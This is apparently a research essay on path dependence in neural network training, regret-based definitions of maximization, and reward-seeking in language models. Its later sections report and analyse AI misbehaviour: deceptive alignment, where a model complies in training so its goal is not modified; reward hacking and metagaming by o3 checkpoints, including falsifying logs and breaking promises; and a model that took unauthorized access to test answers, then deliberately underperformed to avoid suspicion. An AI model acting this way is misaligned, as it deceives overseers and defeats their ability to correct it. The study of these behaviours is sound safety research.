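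The starting weights matter because the training example doesn't determine what the model should predict for (1, 0). A second example, with a target of 1 for that input, would leave (1, 1) as the only solution, and both runs would converge to it. A small penalty on large weights would also slowly bring the runs together. If we add 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, the error on the training example still halves about every three steps, but the difference between the weights takes about 700 steps to halve.

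### Damage that later training did not repair

Kittens that can't see out of one eye early in life may never see well with it, even if the eye later works normally. Biologists call the window in which this happens a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar period in an image classifier. They blurred its training images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the data, they switched to the sharp originals and trained for 160 more epochs.

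If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much worse, with up to three times the error of one trained only on sharp images. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30, and little or none when they came later. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels during the early epochs caused no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, presumably because noise contains no misleading patterns to learn.

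Achille and colleagues estimated how strongly a network's output depended on the weights in each layer. The middle layers mattered most in a normal network, but the top layer mattered most in a network first trained on blurred images. If the training on blurred images lasted too long, this hardly changed after the switch to sharp ones.

They conclude that no amount of extra training can undo the damage. Their main experiment tested 160 epochs, so they can't distinguish permanent damage from very slow recovery. They still found a critical period when they kept the learning rate constant, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the steps had become too small by the time the sharp images were introduced.

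### When a run settles on a valley

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked how early the outcome of a run becomes fixed. They trained an image classifier for a while, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different random data orders and image alterations. They then mixed the final weights of the two copies in various proportions and measured the error of each mixture. If a ridge separates the two solutions, some of the mixtures have high error. In the single-weight network, for example, the mixtures of the solutions at −1 and 2 cross the ridge at 0.

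When the copies separated at the very start, some mixtures did no better than random guessing in every network except the smallest. When they separated later, the two solutions were in the same basin, a region of low loss with no ridge on the straight line between them.

| Network | Images | Share of training after which copies ended in the same basin |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small) | 1.5% |
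| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 (small) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (large) | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained the late copies of the two smaller networks for a full-length run after they separated, and the results were the same.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness from training. They trained two copies of a model on the same data in the same order, after making a small change to one copy's weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different basins. Just 0.5 per cent of the way through training, changes of the same size had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, produced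 a ridge between the copies.

Two networks can have a ridge between them and still behave the same way. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the function a network computes, but mixing the old weights with the new ones can give bad results. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo such swaps, and the ridges remained. The copies also represented images differently in their later layers, so they had probably learned somewhat different functions.

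Two networks in the same basin can still behave differently. In the two-weight example, every mixture of (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) has zero loss, yet the predictions for the input (1, 0) range from 1 to 2.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that two models with no barrier between them may work by different mechanisms. So Frankle and colleagues' percentages show when training settles on a region of weights, but some of the model's behaviour may still be undetermined at that point.

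The timing also differs for language models that have already been pretrained. Kwok and colleagues made small changes to BERT, an early language model, during finetuning, which is further training on a narrower task. On two tasks, the copies ended up furthest apart, as measured by the ridges between them, when they started from the checkpoint with the most pretraining.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

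The best-known evidence that repeated runs can behave differently also comes from BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) finetuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

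On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two agreed on 93.1 per cent of the answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. A model can do well on the usual examples by assuming that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first, and some models relied on this shortcut much more than others. As with the input (1, 0), the training data do little to determine the answer for the swapped sentences.

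*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that models relying on the shortcut and models using grammar lay in separate basins. The finetuning lasted only three epochs, so these experiments don't show what would have happened at convergence.

Differences between runs can also be smaller than they look. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) finetuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Some runs do well only because the test happens to contain questions that suit them. The paper estimates that with unlimited test questions, the figures would be 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation was therefore luck with the test,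 but such luck can't account for a range from 0 to 66 per cent.

Newer systems show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech recognition model from the same starting weights. The resulting models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The model that scored best on the first set scored worst on the second.

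Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new runs of small language models. With the five original runs, there are now ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has its own random seed, which determines its starting weights and the composition of its batches. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had suddenly spiked during training.

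Models trained from different seeds agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The score peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there for the rest of training, which was more than nine tenths of the 143,000 steps. On questions with four equally popular options, a score of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about five questions in eight.

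The random seed may matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Early in training, these probabilities became more alike, then quickly less alike. Later, those of larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of smaller models never did. The models agreed more reliably on common words and function words than on rare words and content words. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that models with 1.3 billion parameters still varied greatly on most benchmarks after 100 billion tokens, even when they all saw the data in the same order. Their average loss on text was relatively stable, so it was a poor indicator of this variation.

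### The order of the data

Developers often change the mix of data during pretraining, for example by adding more code and mathematics towards the end. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, study whether the early mix limits what a model can learn later. They compare two models trained on different early data and then on the same later data, and define the effect of the early mix as the difference in loss as the number of later steps goes to infinity. This definition excludes differences that further training would erase.

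In small-scale experiments, some image classifiers first learned random labels while others started on the real task. All of them then trained on the real task for much longer. Narrow networks that had started with random labels stayed less accurate, although they had enough capacity for the task. In wide enough networks, the starting task made almost no difference. The narrow networks also reused more of the units they had used to fit the random labels than the wide networks did.

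The language models had 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion parameters. They trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, and all trained on mostly English for the second half. At every size, models that started on something other than English ended with a higher loss on English. But the models that started on English had also trained on about twice as much of it, and each half had a fixed budget. Some of the gap is probably ordinary undertraining on English, so I would treat it as an upper bound on path dependence.

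To remedy this, they used batches from a small sample of the English data for 30 per cent of the updates throughout training. In the billion-parameter models, this reduced the English loss in every combination they tested.

We can calculate the effect of training data order exactly for individual steps. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and two sources of data. Source A has a loss of ½(w − 1)² and source B has a loss of ½(w − 2)². With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A followed by a step on B takes the weight to 0.29, while the reverse order takes it to 0.28. The order matters because the first step moves the weight, which changes the slope of the loss for the second step. If the two resulting models then go through the same further training on these sources, the gap between their weights shrinks by a tenth at each step.

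Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, looked in four large language models for a trace of the order in which they had seen two data sources. He used the slopes and curvatures of the loss on each source to predict the direction in which the order should shift the weights. With this prediction, he could identify which of two models had seen which order in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The trace faded with further training.

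Whole phases of early data can have more durable effects. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), abstract, non-linguistic data improved question answering most when it came before ordinary language pretraining, less when it came partway through, and not at all on average when it came afterward. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested another kind of artificial early data on a model with 3 billion parameters. Its effect on each category of downstream task had the same sign in all three seeds, so such effects are systematic rather than accidents of the random seed.

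The earliest data isn't always the most influential, though. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports results for models that were later finetuned on mathematics. Under one method of generating text, these models behaved most safely if safety data had been present from the start of pretraining. Under a more standard method, introducing the data after about 20 per cent of training worked best.

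### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can end in very different models, because what a model learns first affects what it learns next. To predict the result, we would need to know the order in which the model learns things. Under low path dependence, similar runs reach essentially the same solution whatever happens early on. We would then only need to know which solution the architecture and training method favour overall, among those that fit the data.

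The main theoretical case for low path dependence comes from Chris Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They trained image classifiers many times from random starting weights and recorded how often each pattern of test predictions appeared. These frequencies correlated strongly with an estimate of how often each pattern would appear if one drew weights at random and kept only those that fitted the training data. This suggests that the architecture's built-in preference for some functions, mostly simple ones, explains much of where training ends up, and that the details of the path have a smaller effect.

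Individual runs can differ greatly even if this result holds. In the two-weight example, if we draw both starting weights from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, gradient descent produces predictions for (1, 0) that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Drawing weights from the same bell curve and keeping only pairs that add up to 2 gives the same spread of predictions. Mingard's account would be perfectly right about this model, but each run's prediction would still depend on its starting weights. We can predict a single outcome from the architecture only if nearly all the weights that fit the data give the same prediction.

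In *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, Jialin Mao and colleagues (2024) tracked the predictions of many image classifiers throughout training. The networks differed in architecture, size, optimizer and starting weights, yet their predictions passed through the same small region of the space of possible predictions, which a few dimensions could describe well. Architecture visibly affected the path the predictions took, while the other choices had little effect on it. Larger networks followed a similar path faster.

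Language models show a similar regularity. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined 1,314 checkpoints from three architectures, with six seeds each. All the models first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer word sequences. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models on the same data in random order and in three orders of linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, but spent different amounts of time in each.

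These studies mostly describe what the runs have in common on typical data, where McCoy's 100 models would also have looked almost identical. I think the two bodies of evidence are consistent, because the data and architecture largely determine behaviour where there is plenty of training data, and the path of training matters more where there is little.

The training recipe also affects how much the starting weights matter. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied an image classifier's starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, every network fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent with the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed this gap. Adam, an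 optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap from 26.5 points to 4.3. A well-tuned standard recipe with a high learning rate and a penalty on large weights reduced the gap to zero and reached 94.2 per cent test accuracy.

Das and colleagues explain this with a model much like the two-weight example, in which plain gradient descent preserves a quantity that a penalty gradually removes. The amount removed depends on the penalty's strength multiplied by the sum of all the learning rates so far, not on the number of epochs. When this product was about 0.9, test accuracy still varied by 17.4 points across starting scales. At about 4.7, it varied by less than 1 point. These accuracies were averaged over ten seeds at each scale, so a range of zero means only that the starting scale no longer affected average accuracy. Individual networks could still have disagreed about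 particular images.

### Replaying evolution

Lenski's frozen bacteria serve as checkpoints, so biologists can run an experiment much like Frankle's with them. The medium in the flasks has always contained citrate as well as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't consume citrate when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers rose sharply. The other eleven had not, though they had been exposed to citrate for just as long.

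In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) tested two explanations for how one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate. The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation in bacteria that earlier mutations had prepared for it. They revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, bacteria from every point would be equally likely to evolve the ability.

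No citrate users arose from 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or from 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had occurred by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see its effect.

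Early training can also leave a benefit that a model's performance doesn't show. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models whose training switched completely from one language to another kept internal traces of the first language even when they had no measurable skill left in it, and that these traces could help later learning.

How much a population's history mattered in the flasks depended on the conditions of selection. Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* in medium where citrate was the main or only food, and obtained 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, glucose was available every day and selection for a weak ability to use citrate was much less direct. Similarly, adding the example (1, 0) to the two-weight model's training data would remove the effect of its starting weights.

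The comparison is limited because using citrate would have benefited all twelve populations, and most of them just lacked the variants they needed to do so. In Grafen's terms, if citrate use is in the feasible set, those populations always had potential for selection, and a suitable series of mutations could still change them. The two-weight model that ends at (2.5, −0.5), by contrast, already has the lowest possible loss, so moving to (1, 1) would not improve its objective.

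### What further training would erase

Whether a difference between two runs would survive exact convergence depends on how it affects the loss.

| Difference between two runs | Example | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Both are in the same valley, but one is further along | weights of 1.49 and 2 | erases it |
| They saw recent data in a different order | weights of 0.29 and 0.28 | erases it |
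| They are in valleys of different depth | weights of −1 and 2 | leaves it, unless noise or larger steps carry one run over the ridge |
| They fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere | weights of (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) | leaves it, unless new data or a penalty distinguishes them |

Differences caused only by stopping at different times, such as before and after grokking, belong in the first row. The traces that Sweeney found probably belong in the second. McCoy's results look most like the last row, because the models scored almost equally well on the usual task. If so, finetuning the models to convergence on the same data would preserve many of their differences, but adding sentences with swapped subjects and objects could remove them. The damage from early blur could belong in the third row, or it could be a slow case of the first.

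To test whether further training would close the gap between two runs, a developer could continue both on the same data and compare their behaviour as well as their losses. In the two-weight example without a penalty, the gap between the predictions for (1, 0) falls from 2 to 1.76 after three steps, then levels off at 1.5. With the small penalty, the gap is almost the same for the first 30 steps but nearly vanishes after thousands more. A gap that has stopped shrinking over a short continuation may still close in a much longer one.

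## What it takes to call a trained model a maximizer

The first section's conclusion, that trained models are not maximizers of their objectives, must be about how the models behave or what they aim at. It can't be about their training history, because training favours higher scores however early it stops.

### Regret

An as-if maximizer attains the best value over a stated feasible set. We can measure how far a system falls short of this by its regret:

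regret = best value in the feasible set − value attained

For a loss, regret is the loss attained minus the lowest loss available.

Suppose a controller sets the temperature of a storeroom that holds fruit on half the days and bread dough on the other half. Fruit earns a reward of 6 at 4°C, and dough earns 10 at 27°C. Both rewards fall by one point for each degree of error until they reach zero. The controller's only weight is the temperature it sets, and it can't detect what is in the room. If training starts at 8°C, small steps along the gradient bring the setting down to 4°C and keep it there. The average reward is then 3, because dough earns nothing at that temperature.

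| Feasible set | Best option | Best average reward | Regret at 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings within 5 degrees of the current one | 4°C | 3 | 0 |
| All settings of the weight | 27°C | 5 | 2 |
| All policies, including those that respond to the contents | 4°C for fruit, 27°C for dough | 8 | 5 |

The same controller is a perfect as-if maximizer when compared only with versions that have slightly different weights, but it misses five eighths of the reward available to some policy. Like the deaf animal that always eats, it does well only when compared with options that ignore the missing information.

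If training had stopped at 5°C, the average reward would have been 2.5 and the regret over all policies 5.5. Stopping early would account for only 0.5 of this regret, the starting temperature for 2, and the lack of a sensor for 3. The regret would still have been 5 if training had run forever, so early stopping explains little of the model's failure to maximize in this case, contrary to the opening argument.

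Regret over all policies is sometimes easy to measure in real models. On a set of mathematics problems that all have checkable answers, it is the model's failure rate. Regret over all the weights of an architecture is harder to measure because nobody can search them all. The shortfalls of 0.16 and 0.25 estimated earlier for Chinchilla are its regrets over all its weights and over all predictors, respectively, and both came from a fitted formula.

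We also have to choose the objective before looking at the behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that even a bottle cap maximizes some objective, such as one that awards 1 for whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else. The choice also matters for a model trained with a penalty, which may have no regret on the penalized objective but a lot on the reward.

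### The limit or a matter of degree

One position is that only a system at the limit of training should be called a maximizer. "Maximum" is an exact word, and Grafen's proofs are about exact optimality. Strictness is also useful in practice, because if a system exactly maximizes a known objective, we can predict its behaviour in any situation that affects the objective by working out the best option. We can't do this for a system that only comes close. Suppose the storeroom holds dough on only one day in a thousand, and the controller now has a sensor but ignores it. It spoils the dough every time, yet its average reward is 5.994 out of a possible 6.004, a regret of only 0.01.

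The problem with this position is that reaching the limit of training is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the maximum. The controller at 4°C has reached the limit of its training and still earns 3 out of a possible 8. A network could also learn to choose a best move in every tic-tac-toe position while its loss was still falling, because further training would make it more confident in moves it already preferred. The third premise of the opening argument, that a system is a maximizer only if its training reached a limit, is therefore false for behaviour. If we required an exact maximum instead and judged language models by their output probabilities, none could qualify wherever outputs differ in reward, because a softmax policy always gives inferior outputs some probability. The word "maximizer" would then no longer distinguish finished from unfinished training.

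Alternatively, one can treat maximization as a matter of degree and report the regret. Regret allows some predictions about unfinished models because it limits how often a model can make mistakes that lose many points. If a mistake loses 1 point and a model's regret over all policies is 0.02, the model can make that mistake on at most 2 per cent of its training inputs. In the storeroom, the regret is 0.01 and the mistake loses 10 points, so it can happen on at most one day in a thousand, which is how often it does happen.

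The bound doesn't apply to inputs that never came up in training. We also can't tell from a measure of degree how much regret is too much. A regret of 0.01 may be negligible to the owner of the fruit but unacceptable to the baker.

### Reinforced dispositions

Someone could accept all of this and still object that "maximizer" misdescribes what training produces. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) make this objection about organisms in *The Past Explains the Present*, where they call it a seductive error to treat evolution's "goal" as the organism's goal. They argue that past selection built mechanisms that produce adaptive behaviour today only as far as present conditions resemble past ones in the relevant ways.

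One of their examples is that foraging animals approximately follow the marginal value theorem, under which an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there drops to the habitat's average. Tooby and Cosmides think this match between behaviour and theory itself needs explaining. An animal might achieve it by leaving whenever it has gone a minute without finding a berry. That habit could work well in the habitat where it evolved and badly in one where berries are much scarcer.

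This objection doesn't depend on whether selection has finished. Tooby and Cosmides argue that most of an organism's design reflects completed selection, in which the successful genes have already spread to everyone. Even in a population with neither scope nor potential for selection, animals could still follow habits like the one-minute rule. So their view doesn't support an argument that relies on training stopping early.

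The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimization target of systems trained by reinforcement learning. One might think so because, under the softmax rule, π(a)[r(a) − r̄], reward determines how much training changes each logit, but the policy doesn't need reward as an input. A model that earns reward for fixing a bug becomes more likely to repeat the computation that led to the fix, whether or not that computation involved reward.

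*Two notions of a goal*, which discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes the states that an agent acts to bring about from the metric that measures its success. The two can differ in an agent whose training has a cut-off, because after deployment the agent only chooses actions and no longer learns from the metric. Turner applied his view to cheating by language models when he commented, as TurnTrout, on an OpenAI study of misbehaviour in reasoning models. He wrote that the AI optimizes for things such as passing the tests, and that this differs from starting out wanting reward.

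### Systems that pursue reward

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what training optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through options for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though its designer optimized it to keep water in. They argue that training can produce optimizers, especially when the training tasks are varied.

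Their toy model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and has to cover N kinds of task, each of which needs a different policy. If it tunes the model for each kind separately, each gets P/N bits. Training could instead spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits of its own on whatever task the model meets. Each task then gets

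(P − f(x))/N + x

To see the effect, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Kinds of task | Bits per task without internal search | Best value of x | Bits per task with internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, internal search barely helps with ten kinds of task but gives a tenfold advantage with a thousand, though they acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications. Gradient descent must also be able to reach the search procedure through changes that improve performance more or less steadily. A partly built search procedure may be useless, so training might never produce a complete one, or might stop before it does.

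The toy model covers whether a system searches, but not what it searches for. The behavioral selection model from the first section, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, treats reward as one possible target. A model that works out what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards, and does it, scores well in many environments, whereas an aim suited to one environment may fail in the next. Language models also learn about reward from their pretraining text, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

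A follow-up by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI's motivations. The follow-up also predicts that AI motivations will evolve during deployment, much as culture has shaped human motives that selection in the ancestral environment doesn't explain.

The two camps are closer than they appear, because working out what the grader will score highly and then doing it could itself be a disposition that reward has reinforced. They disagree about how often training reinforces that disposition and how much of a model's behaviour it governs. Experiments can help answer both questions.

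### Why the score doesn't reveal the goal

A perfect score doesn't show that a system pursues reward, since a perfect tic-tac-toe player could be a table that lists a move for every position. Hubinger and colleagues also describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward in training, and they would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors. This is another case of systems that fit the training data equally well but generalize differently.

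A system can even get a perfect score because it has a different goal. In another of their examples, an agent has five episodes and wants to reach corner B in as many of them as possible. Training rewards reaching corner A and lasts only for the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training will change its goal to A, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it will reach B three times. An agent that understands this will go to A in both training episodes and get a perfect score.

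A poor score doesn't show that a system isn't pursuing reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI give the example of a model that recognizes a test of its alignment but wrongly concludes that the test rewards it for always following instructions. Such a model could pursue reward wholeheartedly and still have high regret. Unfinished training can easily leave such mistakes, so the opening argument also fails for internal goals. Its premises concern how far a model falls short of the maximum, which is poor evidence of what the model is aiming at.

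Knowing whether a model has goals still helps predict its behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent reward-seeker would take up new ways of getting reward as they became available. A model that had learned only habits tuned to the training tasks would be unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

### Cheating and reasoning about graders

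"Reward hacking" is an ambiguous label for the behaviour in dispute. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two meanings. The first is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces undesired behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, as when a model learns to flatter users because raters like flattery. The second is task gaming, in which a model cheats on the task in its prompt, for example by writing the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem. Neither behaviour requires the model to represent reward.

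Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for more direct signs in the reasoning models write before answering. They studied a part of OpenAI o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

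Metagaming became more common during this training, on tests of both capability and alignment. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on the alignment tests, although the model had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning can't explain the whole increase, since metagaming also rose in a scenario where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also searched its environment more often for a supposed grader.

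Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the rate of successful reward hacking they observed in training nevertheless remained very low over this period. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that training models on overt reward hacking made them misbehave on unrelated prompts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of that study's tests and found no such misbehaviour.

Later training had mixed effects. In a scenario that pushes the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the end of this stage and deployment, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have acquired better motives or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight, and OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which. In a test where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned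 actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

These observations don't distinguish an internal goal from a learned habit. A phrase such as "maximize final reward" could express an aim or just be a way of talking that the model picked up in training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't tell from the model's written reasoning why it took misaligned actions. They conclude that metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward and isn't harmful in itself, but could help a model get around oversight. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examines their published transcripts and expresses doubt that they show metagaming at all.

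Safety training may not prevent later capability training from increasing a model's reasoning about reward. An exchange in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI as having seen this increase in models that had already had safety training. OpenAI had not studied this in depth.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader by changing those beliefs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with checkpoints from the same stage of o3's training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the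 other, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it or might treat it as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users over the grader on the grounds that graders would reward this.

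The documents also have side effects. With the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both drew attention to honesty. Similarly, documents about a grader that favors a certain coding style might make a model use that style more just by mentioning it. According to OpenAI's account of the method, this is why each set of documents pits the grader against another authority, such as users, the company's leadership or a fictional EU regulation.

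Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison with three features of coding style across 14 coding tests. On average, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the amount varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the preference between them changed comparatively little. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and shifted the behaviour of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86.

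This is much better evidence of an internal goal than written reasoning is. A fixed habit of finishing tasks at any cost would have produced the same behaviour in both copies of the late checkpoint. The 78-point gap means the model's choice depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. At least in this setting, that fits the definition of an internal goal as a represented aim that a system uses to choose its actions. It also fits the view that training reinforces dispositions, since following the grader may be one of them.

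The method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model the public used.

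Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorized access to a test's answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution to avoid suspicion. If the report describes the model's reasons correctly, the model accepted a lower score than it could have gotten to pass inspection.

They conclude that reinforcement learning can make models more reward-seeking as training goes on, and they expect the tendency to grow in future models. Adding training situations may not remove it, because a reward-seeker that correctly judges what the grader will reward earns as much reward as a model with the intended aims.

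### What the limit can predict about a stopped model

Many predictions about advanced AI start from what training would produce if it continued long enough. Whether they apply to a model whose training stopped earlier depends on how much the predicted trait affects reward. Suppose two dispositions each start with half of a model's probability, and one earns slightly less reward on average. Under the replicator equation, the lower-reward disposition's probability declines as follows.

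| Average reward lost | Time for its share to fall to 1% | Its share at time 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 47.5% |
| 0 | never | 50% |

The limit argument correctly implies that both dispositions that raise the loss will eventually disappear. But in a run that stops at time 100, one is gone and the other has hardly changed. A mistake's contribution to the average loss is its severity multiplied by its frequency, so a serious mistake that is very rare in training can persist as easily as a trivial one that is common. In real training, though, what a model learns from common situations may carry over to rare ones.

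In this model, the stopping time doesn't matter for a disposition that doesn't lower training reward, because the reward is the same with or without it. Other influences, such as a penalty on large weights, might still strengthen or weaken the disposition.

Hubinger and colleagues' own argument about extensive training involves both kinds of case. They assume that a model searches for ways to achieve some objective of its own, and that training on varied tasks brings its behaviour to the optimum for the training objective. The model must then have learned what the training objective is. They describe three ways this could happen:

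- The training objective becomes the model's own.
- The model comes to value whatever it understands the training objective to be.
- The model keeps a different objective and complies so that training won't change it, which they call deceptive alignment.

They expect a model that pursues both its own objective and the training objective to be unstable, because the compromise lowers its reward. A model whose training stopped early could still be making that compromise, particularly if it lost little reward by doing so. But all three outcomes on the list can earn the maximum reward, so even unlimited training wouldn't select among them on the basis of reward.

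Hubinger and colleagues need a further premise about how training arrives at one of several equally good solutions to predict which outcome is likely. They argue that more paths lead to deception, because most objectives that fit the training data differ from the training objective elsewhere, and once a model understands the training objective well enough to comply with it, training puts little further pressure on the model's own objective. This assumes that outcomes with more paths leading to them are more likely, which could be wrong if gradient descent reaches some objectives much more easily than others.

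Deception also requires that the model care about what happens after its weights change, know that training is selecting it for some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. The approaching end of training could satisfy the last condition. A model might therefore plan around the point where training stops, even if it is still far from the maximum.

Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy also generally assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A language model samples only a tiny fraction of its possible outputs. If it never interferes with the process that computes its reward, training can't directly reinforce interference, however much reward that would bring. Anyone who predicts that models will learn to interfere therefore has to explain how they would first try it, perhaps by reasoning about it in advance.

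Højmark and colleagues forecast more reward-seeking by extending a trend across checkpoints of an unfinished run, without relying on the limit. They assume that following the grader will keep earning reward in new environments. Such trends can reverse. For example, small models learned to use the examples in their prompts, then stopped doing so while their loss kept falling. Repeating the measurement on later checkpoints, including after safety training, would show whether this trend also reverses.
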